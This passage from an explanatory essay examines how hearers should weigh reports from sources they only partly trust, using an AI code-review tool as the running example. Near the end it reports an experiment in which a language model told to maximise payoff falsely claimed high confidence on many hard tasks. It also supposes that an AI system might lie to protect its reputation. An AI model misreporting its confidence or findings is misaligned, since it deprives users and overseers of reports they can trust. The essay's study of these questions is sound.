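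Collins and colleagues also found that people believed a claim less after hearing it from an unreliable character, such as medical advice from a drug addict. Belief fell by 0.7 points in one experiment and 1.7 in another. The coin-flipping model rules this out, but Noor and Yang's model allows it when the hearer suspects a process that tends to favor the false answer. If the reviewer suspected that the tool flags exactly the changes that are sound, a flag would lower her probability of a flaw whenever her trust was below about 56%.

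### Confirmation bias without a biased rule

A distrustful hearer can show what looks like confirmation bias, discounting reports that contradict her, because how much she trusts the source after a report depends on what she believed before it. Suppose the reviewer now thinks there is a 20% chance that the tool guesses, flagging half of all changes whether or not they are sound. If the tool flags a change she thought was sound, her trust in it falls from 80% to 59%, but if it clears the change, her trust rises to 87%.

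Noor and Yang measure the effect by the hearer's average posterior, weighting each signal by how often the described process would produce it under her own prior. If she trusts the source completely, this average equals her prior. With these numbers, the reviewer's average falls from 10% to 8%, while a developer who starts at 90% averages 92%. The general result assumes that the hearer never updates in the opposite direction from a Bayesian who trusts the source. Under that assumption, limited trust reinforces strong priors on either side if and only if the described process is more accurate than the suspected one in both states. If the suspected process is more accurate in both states, strong priors move towards the middle on average. The level of τ affects only the size of these biases.

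Even with confirmation bias in this sense, the two people can move closer together when they see the same reports. If the change is flawed and the tool is honest, the reviewer's average posterior is 30% and the developer's is 94%, and the gap narrows because the reviewer moves more. Both use the same likelihoods, and a flag raises both their estimates.

Psychologists often mean a stronger effect, in which the same mixed evidence makes both sides more confident. Lord, Ross and Lepper found this in a 1979 experiment where supporters and opponents of capital punishment read evidence about deterrence. Noor and Yang show that their model can reproduce the effect only if the two sides suspect different things. Suppose the reviewer thinks the change is sound and suspects the tool is rigged to flag everything, while the developer thinks the change is faulty and suspects the tool is rigged to clear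 everything. After one flag and one clearance, the reviewer's probability that the change is faulty falls from 10% to 4%, and the developer's rises from 90% to 96%, because each discounts only the report they expected from a rigged tool.

That calculation follows Noor and Yang in treating each signal as a separate draw, so the vendor might rig one report and not the next. The result no longer holds if the tool is either always rigged or always honest. After one flag and one clearance, both people know that the tool neither flags everything nor clears everything. The two reports then cancel out, and both people keep their priors.

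### A ceiling on the force of a report

A better tool would seem to be the natural answer to a sceptical reviewer. Suppose the vendor brings out a perfect one that flags every flawed change and no sound ones. With complete trust, one flag would settle the question. For a hearer who suspects a source that always says "flaw", the likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{\tau\cdot 1+(1-\tau)}{\tau\cdot 0+(1-\tau)}=\frac{1}{1-\tau}$$

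This is 5 at τ = 0.8, so perfect evidence takes the reviewer from 10% to only 36%. To reach 95% after one flag she would need a ratio of 171, which requires her trust to be above 99.4%. If her trust were below 74%, no improvement in the tool's accuracy could get her past her 30% threshold with a single flag. (The ceiling and the results about repeated reports below are elementary consequences of the mixture formula, worked out here for the running example.)

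The physicist E. T. Jaynes analysed a case with the same structure in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, part of his textbook *Probability Theory* (2003). A published experiment reported that a Mrs Stewart had guessed 9,410 of 37,100 cards correctly, when chance predicted 7,420 with a standard deviation of 77. If chance and telepathy were the only explanations, these figures would make telepathy almost certain. But readers also consider recording errors, selective reporting, trickery and fraud, which Jaynes groups as deception. Deception could produce the figures just as easily as telepathy could, so they don't favour telepathy over deception. If a reader's prior is one in a million for telepathy and one in a thousand for deception, her posterior for telepathy cannot rise above about 0.1%, and more extreme figures would only make her more confident of deception.

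Jaynes concluded that people who are reasoning correctly can disbelieve a truthful person, and this had happened to him. He and G. L. Bretthorst had found a way to estimate the frequencies in a signal that improved the resolution by orders of magnitude. Jaynes thought that colleagues would have believed a claimed improvement of 50% at once, but they found it easier to believe that the two were charlatans. The doubters were convinced after they could run free copies of the programs on data they chose themselves, which ruled out deception.

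The ceiling of 5 depends on what the hearer suspects. If she thinks a dishonest tool would guess, the same 20% of suspicion gives a ceiling of 9. If she thinks it would never flag a sound change, there is no ceiling. The calculation also holds ρ and τ fixed while the advertised accuracy improves, and Noor and Yang warn that both may change with the description. A hearer may reasonably treat the description as evidence about the seller. If the claim of perfection lowers the reviewer's trust from 80% to 70%, the ceiling drops to 3.3, and a flag from the tool advertised as perfect changes her belief about as much as one from the original.

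### Reports against the suspected motive

The reviewer's suspicion does not change the strength of a clearance as evidence. A tool that flags everything never clears a change, so a clearance must have come from the described process. The probability of a clearance is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 if the change is flawed and 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 if it is sound. The 0.8 cancels, leaving a ratio of 1 to 9, the same as with complete trust. Her probability of a flaw falls from 10% to 1.2%.

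Because the hearer discounts the tool's flags but takes its clearances at full strength, an honest tool moves her beliefs towards "sound". Her average posterior that a change is flawed, in Noor and Yang's sense, is 5.8%, below her prior of 10%. When a change really is flawed, her average posterior still rises to 24%, but it would have risen to 45% if she had trusted the tool completely.

A clearance also raises her trust to 100%. If the tool works the same way every day, clearing one change proves that it doesn't flag everything, and its next flag on another change raises her belief from 10% to 50%. An honest tool clears 82% of changes, so in ordinary use she would soon drop this suspicion. A narrower suspicion could last longer. If she suspects the tool of flagging everything that a rival contractor writes, clearances of other people's code don't help. And if the vendor might rig each report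 separately, one clearance is no evidence that the next report is honest.

A clearance has its full effect only if the reviewer also knows whether a dishonest vendor would prefer to flag or to clear. If she thinks a dishonest vendor is equally likely to flag everything or clear everything, she discounts a first report of either kind to a likelihood ratio of about 4.6.

### Unanimous reports

Suppose the vendor supplies many separate checks of a single change, each with the advertised 90% and 10% rates and each making its errors independently of the others. The reviewer's suspicion is about the vendor, so she thinks that either all the checks are as described or all are rigged to flag everything. After n flags and no clearances, the likelihood ratio is

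$$\frac{\tau\,(0.9)^n+(1-\tau)}{\tau\,(0.1)^n+(1-\tau)}$$

| Flags, with no clearance | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a flaw | Trust in the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 27% | 42% |
| 2 | 4.1 | 31% | 26% |
| 3 | 3.9 | 30% | 23% |
| 5 | 3.4 | 27% | 19% |
| 10 | 2.4 | 21% | 12% |
| 20 | 1.5 | 14% | 5% |

The reviewer approves the change after one flag, rejects it after two or three, and approves it again after four or more. She rejects it after the second flag because honest checks would rarely flag a sound change twice. By then she has almost ruled out that the vendor is honest and the change is also sound. Further flags mainly make her doubt the vendor, since honest checks should sometimes fail to flag even a flawed change.

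One clearance among the twenty reports would have made her practically certain of the flaw, because rigged checks never produce a clearance and the other nineteen flags would regain their full force. Twenty honest checks of a flawed change have an 88% chance of producing at least one clearance, and on average the first arrives at about the tenth check. An honest but imperfect source therefore eventually shows that it isn't rigged by making a mistake that a rigged source would not make. A perfect source makes no such mistake, so while it reports on a flawed change, its ratio is 5 after one flag and still 5 after a thousand. It can show that it is honest only by reporting on something else.

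These results depend on both a persistent source and independent checks. If the vendor instead rigs each report separately with probability 20%, the ratios multiply, reaching 10.8 after two flags and 383 after five, and unanimity is as persuasive as common sense suggests. If the twenty reports are copies of a single check, the ratio stays at 3.3 regardless of the number of copies. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) considers panels of AI advisers, where a user often can't tell how independent the members are. If their errors are independent, the probability that all of them are wrong shrinks exponentially as the panel grows, so a user has good reason to follow a unanimous panel. Correlation between their errors can make that probability far larger.

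Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, find the same rise and fall without any suspicion of dishonesty. They model evidence from a process with a small chance of a hidden failure that affects every observation alike. In their main example, witnesses pick a suspect out of a police line-up. Based on earlier experiments, they assume that a witness identifies a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. If the line-up is biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out, each witness picks him 90% of the time, whether or not he is guilty.

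With even prior odds and a 1% chance of bias, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% after three unanimous witnesses, then declines to 52% after thirteen. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three. Gunn and colleagues' witnesses are much less accurate than the code tool, which is why such a small suspicion of bias is enough to make further agreement reduce the probability of guilt. For the reviewer, a 1% suspicion would make her confidence peak at 88% after three flags and fall to 59% after twenty.

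Gunn and colleagues connect the result with an old rule of Jewish law. The Sanhedrin, which had 23 judges in ordinary capital cases, acquitted a defendant if all of them voted to condemn. Gunn and colleagues assume jury error rates for the judges, a 1% chance that a trial is biased, and a 95% rate of guilty votes in a biased trial. Their formula then gives a 59% probability of guilt after a unanimous guilty vote, 79% with one dissenter and 99% with three. They caution that real judges talk to one another, so the exact figures shouldn't be taken literally.

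A lone dissenter helps less here than a single clearance helped the reviewer, because a biased trial in this model can also produce a dissenting vote. The same is true in the reviewer's case if she suspects that the vendor flags 95% of changes at random. Twenty flags out of twenty then give a ratio of 2.4, nineteen give 3.9 and eighteen give 7.0, so each clearance helps a little but none is decisive. Gunn and colleagues add that if the failed process still carries some information, confidence first falls and later climbs back towards certainty, because enough weak evidence eventually adds up.

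The worst case for an honest tool is a suspected source that makes the same mistakes. If the reviewer suspects a vendor that flags 90% of all changes at random, the vendor's reports on a flawed change would look exactly like the honest tool's. The ratio then approaches 5 and stays there, whatever mixture of flags and clearances the honest checks produce. A dishonest vendor with a reputation to protect has an obvious reason to clear some changes.

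## When the hearer reasons about the speaker's motives

The suspicious reviewer in the earlier examples had a fixed idea of what a dishonest vendor would do, such as flag everything. Often a hearer has to work out the speaker's behavior herself, by asking what someone with the speaker's aims would have said in each state of the world. She then uses the answer as her likelihood in Bayes' rule. Game theorists model this as an equilibrium, in which the speaker does as well as possible given how the hearer interprets messages, and the hearer interprets them correctly given how speakers choose them. If the hearer can't tell an honest speaker apart from the others, she interprets the message in the way that fits the whole group.

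### Silence as bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers in 1981 that a hearer can sometimes learn everything a speaker knows, even when the speaker would rather hide it. This works only if the speaker can prove what is true and cannot forge a proof. Suppose a vendor's code tool catches 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of flaws, and a buyer considers each rate equally likely. The vendor can publish an audited score or say nothing, and the buyer will pay more for a tool she expects to be better.

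If the buyer assumes that a silent vendor's tool is average, at 70%, vendors whose tools score 80% or 90% do better by publishing. The vendors who stay silent then average 60%, so the vendor with 70% publishes too. That lowers the average to 55%, and the vendor with 60% publishes. Only the vendor with 50% has nothing to gain, and the buyer can infer his score from his silence. Economists call this unravelling.

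The argument requires the buyer to know that every vendor has a score. Suppose instead that contractors submit code changes, 10% of which have a flaw, and that half of the contractors have run a conclusive test. A contractor shows the result if it clears the change and says nothing otherwise. Out of 1,000 changes, 550 reach the reviewer without a result, including all 100 flawed ones and 450 of the 900 sound ones. The reviewer should therefore put the probability that a change without a result is flawed at 100/550, or 18%.

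A reviewer who thinks that 90% of contractors run the test expects only 90 sound changes to arrive without a result. She therefore puts the chance of a flaw in a change without a result at 53%, which is above her 30% threshold, and rejects all such changes. At 3 units of harm for each sound change rejected and 7 for each flawed change approved, rejecting them all does 1,350 units of harm, while approving them all would have done 700. When an honest contractor would have shown any result but hasn't run the test, his changes have a flaw 10% of the time, so she treats them as about five times as risky as they are. Even a reviewer with the correct estimate of 18% overestimates his risk, because she can't distinguish his silence from that of a contractor hiding a bad result.

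A reviewer who is not sceptical enough ignores silence and keeps her estimate of the chance of a flaw at 10%. This is right for an honest contractor who has not run the test, but she also applies it to contractors who are hiding a flaw. If 80% of contractors had run the test, the correct estimate for a silent change would be 36%, and she would lose 700 units instead of 540 by approving every silent change. She also penalises candour, because she rejects an honest contractor's change when he reports a flaw his test found, but approves a concealer's change with the same flaw.

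The reviewer is sceptical of the honest contractor even though he has no interests of his own, because her estimate depends on what she thinks contractors in general do. If an AI tool reports no result because it never ran the check, she is just as sceptical of it, unless she can see which checks it ran.

Some speakers can blur the truth as well as withhold it. Deori and Kulkarni (2024), in *Informativeness and Trust in Bayesian Persuasion*, study a speaker who commits in advance to a rule, known to the hearer, for turning facts into messages. They give the example of a social media influencer who rates both average and poor products as "average". If the two kinds are equally common, followers will believe the rating only if she gives it to average products at least as often as to poor ones. Deori and Kulkarni prove that the speaker chooses full disclosure if and only if her objectives align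 completely with the hearer's. An honest system that shares the reviewer's objectives would therefore disclose everything. But the theorem assumes that the hearer knows the speaker's rule, and a suspicious reviewer doubts that they know the system's rule.

### Weak evidence that lowers belief

A prosecutor who calls a single witness with circumstantial evidence may leave a juror less convinced of the defendant's guilt than before. Psychologists call this the weak evidence effect. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022) attributes it to what the juror infers about the evidence the prosecutor didn't present.

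Their model starts with a literal listener, L₀, who takes every message at face value. The speaker wants the hearer to believe a claim w*, whether or not it is true, but also cares to some extent about the actual state w. He chooses message u with probability

$$P_S(u\mid w,w^*)\propto \exp\{\alpha\,[\ln L_0(w\mid u)+b\,\ln L_0(w^*\mid u)]\}$$

where b is the strength of his wish to persuade and α is how consistently he picks the message that serves him best. (Barnett and colleagues write β for b, which is unrelated to the weight on advice.) The sceptical listener reasons backwards from the message:

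$$P_L(w\mid u,w^*)\propto P_S(u\mid w,w^*)\,P(w)$$

If the speaker can only choose among true and equally informative facts, the first term in the speaker's formula is the same for every fact and drops out. He then picks a fact with probability proportional to L₀(w*|u) raised to the power αb. When b is zero, he picks at random and the listener can take the fact at face value. When b is large, he nearly always picks the fact that best supports his claim. Since a true claim usually has strong facts to support it, a weak fact from such a speaker suggests that the claim is false.

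A made-up case from code review shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that 80% of flawed changes allow a working attack on the software, and no sound change does. A suspicious pattern appears in 60% of flawed changes and 30% of sound ones, whether or not an attack is possible. A tool reports only the pattern to a reviewer who thinks the change has a 10% chance of being flawed. If she takes the report at face value, the likelihood ratio is 2 and her probability of a flaw rises to 18%. But if she believes the tool would have demonstrated any attack that existed, she also infers that no attack is possible. The probability of finding the pattern without a possible attack is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for a flawed change and 0.3 for a sound one. The likelihood ratio is then 0.4, and her probability falls from 10% to 4%.

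Barnett and colleagues tested the explanation with a game called the Stick Contest. A judge decides whether five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, average more or less than 5 inches. One contestant wins money if the judge says "longer" and the other if the judge says "shorter". Both contestants see all the sticks, and each shows the judge one. Participants first saw an example set of 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches and said which stick each contestant would show. They then played the judge and gave a rating from 0 to 100 after seeing a stick that was 1 to 4 inches longer or shorter than the 5-inch midpoint.

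The weak case is a 6-inch stick from the contestant who wants the verdict "longer". If all whole-inch lengths are equally likely, the probability that the average exceeds 5 inches is 47% before anyone shows a stick, and a randomly chosen 6-inch stick raises it to 54%. If the contestant always shows the longest stick, none of the others is longer than 6 inches, and the probability drops below 3%. (These percentages are new calculations for the extreme cases of the model.)

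Of the 804 people recruited, 723 completed the task and passed the attention checks. Two thirds of them (485) expected contestants to show their strongest stick first. Those in this group who saw the weak stick gave an average rating of 34.7, where 50 is neutral, so the evidence had moved them away from the claim it supported. The other 238 participants expected a weaker stick first, and those of them who saw the weak stick gave an average rating of 50.1. An earlier version with 708 participants produced a similar difference.

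The experiment links the effect to expectations but doesn't prove that expectations cause it. Barnett and colleagues measured participants' expectations instead of assigning them, and participants always answered the question about the contestants before they judged, which may have prompted them to think about motives. Of the models compared, the one that took account of each person's expectations fitted best, but its lead over the best model without social reasoning was small compared with the standard errors.

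A hearer may expect the strongest evidence even from a speaker who isn't trying to persuade her. A helpful colleague with no stake in the verdict would also mention the attack before the suspicious pattern. The reviewer could therefore draw the same inference about a disinterested tool, and she would be right if the tool had looked for attacks. If it had looked only for patterns, the right answer would be 18%, and her 4% would come from a mistaken belief about what the tool would have found. Barnett and colleagues mention a similar result on faint praise, such as saying that James has very good handwriting. The remark counts against James only if the speaker would know about any more important merits he had.

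### An unbiased adviser with a reason to lie

Contestants in the Stick Contest had publicly known motives. Barnett and colleagues also consider a hearer who infers the speaker's bias from the message itself. A speaker who doesn't want to seem biased may then avoid the strongest evidence. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, shows that an adviser worried about seeming biased can even end up lying to a decision maker who wants exactly what she wants.

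In a simplified version worked out here, an adviser who is never mistaken inspects two changes, one after the other. The reviewer thinks there is an 80% chance that the adviser is unbiased and a 20% chance that the adviser is biased and calls every change flawed. An unbiased adviser wants the reviewer's probability that a change is flawed to be as close to the truth as possible, measured by squared error. The reviewer doesn't find out whether the first change was flawed before hearing about the second.

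Suppose first that unbiased advisers tell the truth. The reviewer hears "flawed" with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.28, of which unbiased advisers contribute only 0.08. Hearing "flawed" therefore lowers her trust in the adviser from 80% to 29%, while hearing "sound" raises it to 100%, because a biased adviser never says it.

Suppose an unbiased adviser finds a flaw in the first change. If she reports it, the reviewer's probability of a flaw rises from 10% to 36%, leaving a squared error of 0.41. If she calls the change sound, the probability falls to zero and the error is 1, so the lie adds 0.59. On the second change, the reviewer's expected error is 0.075 if the adviser reported the flaw, which leaves the reviewer's trust in her at 29%, and zero if she lied, which raises it to 100%. If the second decision matters more than about eight times as much as the first, the adviser serves the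 reviewer better by calling the flawed change sound.

A reviewer who understands this can't take "sound" at face value either. If unbiased advisers call every first change sound, their advice contains no information, and a reviewer who hears "flawed" concludes only that the adviser is biased. A biased adviser would then gain nothing by saying "flawed" and would lose later credibility, so she says "sound" too. Morris proves that an adviser who cares enough about her reputation conveys no information in equilibrium. In the repeated version of his model, an unbiased adviser cares about her reputation only because she wants her good advice to influence later decisions.

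Revealing the truth before the second decision reduces the temptation but doesn't remove it. If the reviewer learns that the first change was flawed, her trust in an adviser who called it flawed returns to 80%, since both kinds of adviser would have done so. Her trust in an adviser who called it sound might still be 100%, if she thought it was an honest mistake.

Shared goals don't prevent this problem, since the interests of Morris's unbiased adviser don't conflict with the reviewer's. The adviser lies because the reviewer suspects a bias in a particular direction and because she cares about her future influence. An AI system trained to be useful over many conversations might come to behave the same way. A system that reports each finding without regard to its future influence would not, but the reviewer would still suspect it of bias. When it correctly reports a flaw, the reviewer's probability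 that the flaw exists moves to 36% instead of 100%. If the reviewer wrongly thinks the system protects its reputation as Morris's adviser does, she may ignore its report altogether.

### A good expert who loses his customers

Morris's adviser has an audience, but the car mechanic in Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki's *Bad Reputation* (2003) may have no customers, because people who fear a bad mechanic can stop coming. Each car is equally likely to need a new engine or a tune-up. A good mechanic wants to do the right repair, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Each customer can see which repairs the mechanic has done before, but not whether they were necessary.

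Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to a customer, the wrong one costs her 2, and staying away is worth 0. If good mechanics choose the right repair, a customer who gives probability p to the mechanic being bad expects

$$(1-p)\cdot 1+p\left(\tfrac12\cdot 1-\tfrac12\cdot 2\right)=1-1.5p$$

and hires him if p is at most 2/3. A bad mechanic replaces engines twice as often as a good one, so each replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad. A tune-up proves that he is good.

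Suppose customers think there is a 60% chance that a mechanic is bad. If he replaces an engine, they raise that to 75%, and nobody hires him again. He then does no more repairs that could change their minds. If he does a tune-up, they know he is good and keep hiring him. A good mechanic who cares enough about future business will therefore do a tune-up even on a car that needs a new engine.

The customer can foresee this. If her suspicion is 60%, she expects even a good mechanic to do the wrong repair half the time, so she stays away. The same is true at any suspicion above 1/2, because one engine replacement would push it over 2/3. The limit for hiring him therefore falls from 2/3 to 1/2. A mechanic whose customers' suspicion is just below 1/2 would then lose them by replacing an engine, so he avoids it too. That lowers the limit to 1/3, then to 1/5, and so on towards zero. A good mechanic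 who cares enough about the future can lose nearly all his business because of a slight suspicion.

This collapse requires the good mechanic to care about his reputation, or customers to think that he does. Suppose he always does the right repair, customers know that good mechanics behave this way, and their suspicion starts at 20%. He loses his customers only if the first four cars all need new engines, which has a probability of 1 in 16. Otherwise an early tune-up permanently clears him of suspicion. But if customers think that good mechanics protect their reputations, they never hire him, so he can't show them that they are wrong. People's beliefs about honest experts, and not just about dishonest ones, can therefore harm an honest expert.

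Ely and Välimäki also found that markets can avoid the losses when both sides have long-run objectives. A one-time customer has no reason to hire a mechanic just to learn about him, but a company that expects to use a code tool for years can accept some poor decisions at first to find out how good it is.

### AI agents that report their own confidence

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, apply these ideas to AI agents. A user has two tasks in sequence and either does each one herself or pays an AI agent to do it. The agent knows its probability of success and reports either high or low confidence. Honest agents report truthfully, while strategic agents report whatever earns them the most in fees. The user doesn't know how honest or able the agent is, and she sees how well it performs only if she delegates.

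In the main numerical case, the user gets 0.50 from doing a task herself. If she delegates, she pays a fee of 0.10 and gets 1 if the agent succeeds and nothing if it fails, so she should delegate when the chance of success is above 60%. The agent succeeds at 85% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones. An able agent finds 80% of tasks easy, and a less able one 20%.

On the last task, suppose the user delegates only after a high report. Every strategic agent then reports high confidence, while honest agents do so only on easy tasks. If g is her probability that the task is easy for the agent and h her probability that the agent is honest, the odds that the task is easy after a high report are

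$$\frac{g}{1-g}\times\frac{1}{1-h}$$

The second factor is the ceiling on a distrusted source from the earlier mixture formula, with h in place of τ. With these payoffs, delegating is worthwhile if the odds are at least 1.8. Arghal and colleagues use this condition to divide the user's possible beliefs into regions:

- **Conditional trust.** The odds are at least 1.8, and the user can delegate after a high report and do the task herself after a low one. If g is 50%, she has to believe there is at least a 44% chance that the agent is honest.
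- **Distrust.** The odds are below 1.8, and she does the task herself whatever the agent reports. This happens if g is 50% and h is 30%. A high report then means only a 56% chance of success to her, even when it comes from an honest agent whose real chance is 85%.
- **Blind trust.** In part of the conditional trust region, there is also an equilibrium in which she delegates whatever the agent reports. She must believe that the agent is very able but not be too sure that it is honest.

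For example, blind trust is possible if g is 74% and h is 50%. The agent earns its fee after either report, so a strategic agent loses nothing by reporting low confidence on easy tasks and high confidence on hard ones. Those reports would exactly cancel the information in honest agents' reports. The user would then ignore all reports and delegate every task, because the average chance of success is 67%. Even when an honest agent warns her that it will probably fail, she delegates the task, which has a 15% chance of success.

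Arghal and colleagues prove that strategic agents never report honestly in equilibrium if reports affect their earnings. Suppose they reported honestly on the last task. The user would believe every report of high confidence and delegate the task. An agent with a hard task would then claim high confidence to earn the fee, since no later task would depend on its reputation.

Honesty on the first task fails for a different reason. If the user expected every agent to be truthful, she would blame bad luck for a failure after a high report, since easy tasks fail 15% of the time. Bluffing therefore wouldn't hurt the agent's reputation. Admitting that the task is hard would lose it the fee and also lower the user's opinion of its ability. This step excludes final-task equilibria that are worse for both sides than another available one, a restriction that the argument for the last task doesn't need.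 Reputation can still limit bluffing on the first task. A strategic agent bluffs on only some of the hard tasks if one failure would lose it the user's trust, a success would not, and it puts less than about 46% of the weight on the first fee.

Arghal and colleagues tested how a language model would behave in this position by having gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model OpenAI released in 2025, play the agent. They told it its true chance of success on each task. It reported high confidence on 98% of the easy tasks and 56% of the hard ones. They calculated that a user who believed these reports would lose 68% of what she could have gained from an honest agent. Even if she knew exactly how often the model bluffed, she could not recover most of this loss, because 71% of it came from information missing from the reports.

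The prompt told the model that it was a strategic agent and should maximise its payoff. The experiment therefore shows how one model distorts its reports when it has a reason to, but doesn't show that a model without such instructions would do the same. A formula that applied Bayes' rule simulated the user, so the estimated losses don't measure human behaviour.

Honest reporting unravels only when the agent has a real incentive to bluff, whereas the discount on silence doesn't require one. An agent that earns nothing from delegation has no such incentive, and if the user knows this, honest reporting can be an equilibrium. If she doesn't know it, her belief that the agent is honest may still be too low for her to delegate. With g at 50% and h at 30%, she turns away an honest agent on every task. She loses an average of 0.25 on each easy task and never sees the results that would show her mistake.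 Arghal and colleagues assume that the user considers only the current task, and they note that a user who planned ahead would experiment with delegating.

Low trust can also reverse the meaning of an honest report. Arghal and colleagues find equilibria in which the user treats low confidence on the first task as at least as good a sign as high confidence, so an honest agent's accurate high report can count against the agent. These equilibria exist only if the user thinks that fewer than half of agents are honest. In the distrust region, an honest agent can't offset the user's distrust by overstating its confidence, because strategic agents already report high confidence on every task they want.

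## Logical models of sincere announcements to sceptical hearers

A reviewer who rejects a developer's warning may think the developer is mistaken or lying. An estimate q of the developer's reliability covers both kinds of wrong report, so it doesn't distinguish between them. Dynamic epistemic logic does distinguish between them, because it describes what people believe, including what they believe about one another's beliefs, and how announcements change those beliefs.

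### An announcement as a change to a model

A model in this logic has a set of situations and specifies which ones each person considers possible. Let p be the statement that a code change has a flaw. The smallest useful model has two situations, one where p is true and one where it is false. The developer, a, has tested the change and knows which situation is actual. The reviewer, b, considers both possible.

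A person believes a statement if it is true in every situation they consider possible. If the change has a flaw, then a believes that p, which logicians write as

$$B_a\,p$$

The reviewer believes neither p nor its negation, ¬p.

In *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (2011), Hans van Ditmarsch treats an announcement as an operation on such a model. When a announces p, b stops considering any situation in which a doesn't believe p, while a's own beliefs stay the same. Only the situation with a flaw remains for b, so she now believes p. The announcement is sincere if a believes p, a lie if he believes ¬p, and a bluff if he believes neither. All three change b's beliefs in the same way, because she hears the same words.

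### The sceptical hearer

Now suppose that b already believes the change is sound. In fact it has a flaw, and a sincerely says so. Three situations matter:

| Situation | Is there a flaw? | Does a believe there is one? | Does b consider it possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (actual) | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | No | No, he believes there is none | Yes |

Under the rule above, the announcement removes situation 3 and leaves b with situation 2. But if b had been sure that a's judgement was correct, she would have considered only situation 3 possible, and the announcement would have left her with none. Every statement would then count as true in all the situations she considers possible, so she would believe everything, including contradictions.

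The sceptical hearer in van Ditmarsch's paper avoids this by accepting an announcement only if it is compatible with what she already believes. Since b believes ¬p, she rejects the announcement and keeps her belief that the change is sound. She may still wonder why a said it. A charitable hearer concludes that he is mistaken:

$$B_b(\neg p\wedge B_a\,p)$$

When a says there is a flaw, a charitable hearer b still believes there is none but accepts that a believes there is one. A suspicious hearer concludes that a also believes there is no flaw and is lying. Van Ditmarsch describes the charitable conclusion, but his formal rule for sceptics doesn't require it and leaves b undecided about whether a is mistaken, lying or bluffing. All three explanations are wrong here, because a is sincere and right.

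Her explanation also depends on how competent she thinks he is. If she is sure that he couldn't have misjudged the change, she can't put his warning down to a mistake and can only think him insincere. An honest expert who contradicts a confident hearer may therefore seem dishonest where a novice would just seem wrong. (This follows from the definitions and is not one of van Ditmarsch's stated results.)

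A hearer can learn something even from a statement she rejects. In a puzzle that van Ditmarsch analyses, Anne and Bill are each told a whole number, 0 or higher, and they know the two numbers are consecutive. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3. Anne claims to know Bill's number. She could only know it if hers were 0, but Bill can tell that hers is 2 or 4, so he knows she is lying. If she had 4, she would have known he couldn't believe her, so he has some reason to think she has 2.

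In another version, Anne truthfully says that she doesn't know Bill's number, and Bill falsely says that he knows hers. She infers that he has 1 and announces, sincerely but wrongly, that she now knows his number. Bill knows that his lie misled her, and he learns from her announcement that she has 2.

### Statements that change when someone hears them

Even if the hearer accepts everything, a true announcement can become false as a result. Suppose a tells b, "The change has a flaw, and you don't believe it has one." This is true when he says it. Once b accepts it, she believes there is a flaw, so the second half becomes false. Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang (2018), in *True Lies*, call such a statement self-refuting because it always becomes false after a truthful announcement.

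Conversely, a false statement can become true when the hearer accepts it. Suppose the change is sound, b is unsure about it, and a says, "The change has a flaw, or you believe it has one." Both halves are false when a says this. The statement is true in only one of the two situations b considers possible, the one with a flaw, so when she accepts it she comes to believe there is a flaw. Her belief makes the second half true, and therefore the whole statement. An auditor who checked the statement afterwards would find it correct, even though it gave b a false belief.

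Ågotnes and colleagues use the term "true lie" for a lie that becomes true when it is announced. In their logic, a lie is any false announcement, whatever the speaker believes. In one of their examples, two friends are each unsure about going to a party. Someone tells each of them that the other is going, so they both go, which makes the lies true. Repeating a statement can also change its truth value more than once. For any sequence of true and false, Ågotnes and colleagues construct a model in which repeating one fixed statement makes it true and false in exactly that order.

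The hearers in this logic accept every announcement, so none of these failures comes from a lack of trust. In the first two examples, the announcement fails because it is partly about the hearer's own beliefs, which change when she hears it. A plain report of a flaw avoids this problem, because hearing it doesn't alter the code. The developer can also avoid it by referring to the time before he spoke, saying that the change has a flaw that b hadn't noticed.

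### Combining sources of unequal trust

A hearer can also accept a surprising announcement by giving up an old belief. *Trust-based belief change*, by Lorini, Jiang and Perrussel, presents a logic called DL-BT in which her response depends on how much she trusts the source. She ranks each situation from 0, the most plausible, to a maximum such as 5. The strength of her belief in a statement is the lowest rank of any situation in which the statement is false. Her trust in a source is graded on the same scale, separately for each statement, so she can trust a tool's verdict of "flawed" more than its verdict of "sound". If she doesn't trust the source on a statement, her ranking stays the same.

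Lorini and colleagues define two policies for a report of p from a source she trusts with grade α:

- **Additive.** She lowers the ranks of all the situations where p is true by the same amount, so that the most plausible of them has rank 0. She raises the ranks of the others by α. She therefore always ends up believing the report, even if α is only 1.
- **Compensatory.** She lowers the ranks of the situations where p is true by α, but never below 0. She raises the ranks of the others by α only if she didn't already believe that p was false.

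In their example, Bill asks two stockbrokers about a share. He trusts Mary with grade 3 when she says that it will rise, and Jack with grade 1 when he says that it won't. Under the additive policy, Bill believes Jack if Jack speaks last. Under the compensatory policy, Bill believes that the share will rise, with strength 3 − 1 = 2.

The compensatory policy seems more sensible, but a true report can lose under it. Suppose two colleagues, each trusted with grade 2, tell the reviewer that a flawed change is sound. A tool that she trusts with grade 3 then correctly reports the flaw. Her belief that the change is sound has strength 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, so she still holds it. On Lorini and colleagues' scale, 2 means "weak" and 3 means "fair", so two weakly trusted sources have outvoted a fairly trusted one. The outcome also depends on the order of the reports, as these new calculations from the definitions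 show:

| Order of the reports | Additive policy | Compensatory policy |
|---|---|---|
| Both colleagues, then the tool | Flawed, strength 3 | Sound, strength 1 |
| One colleague, the tool, the other colleague | Sound, strength 2 | Sound, strength 2 |
| The tool, then both colleagues | Sound, strength 4 | Undecided |

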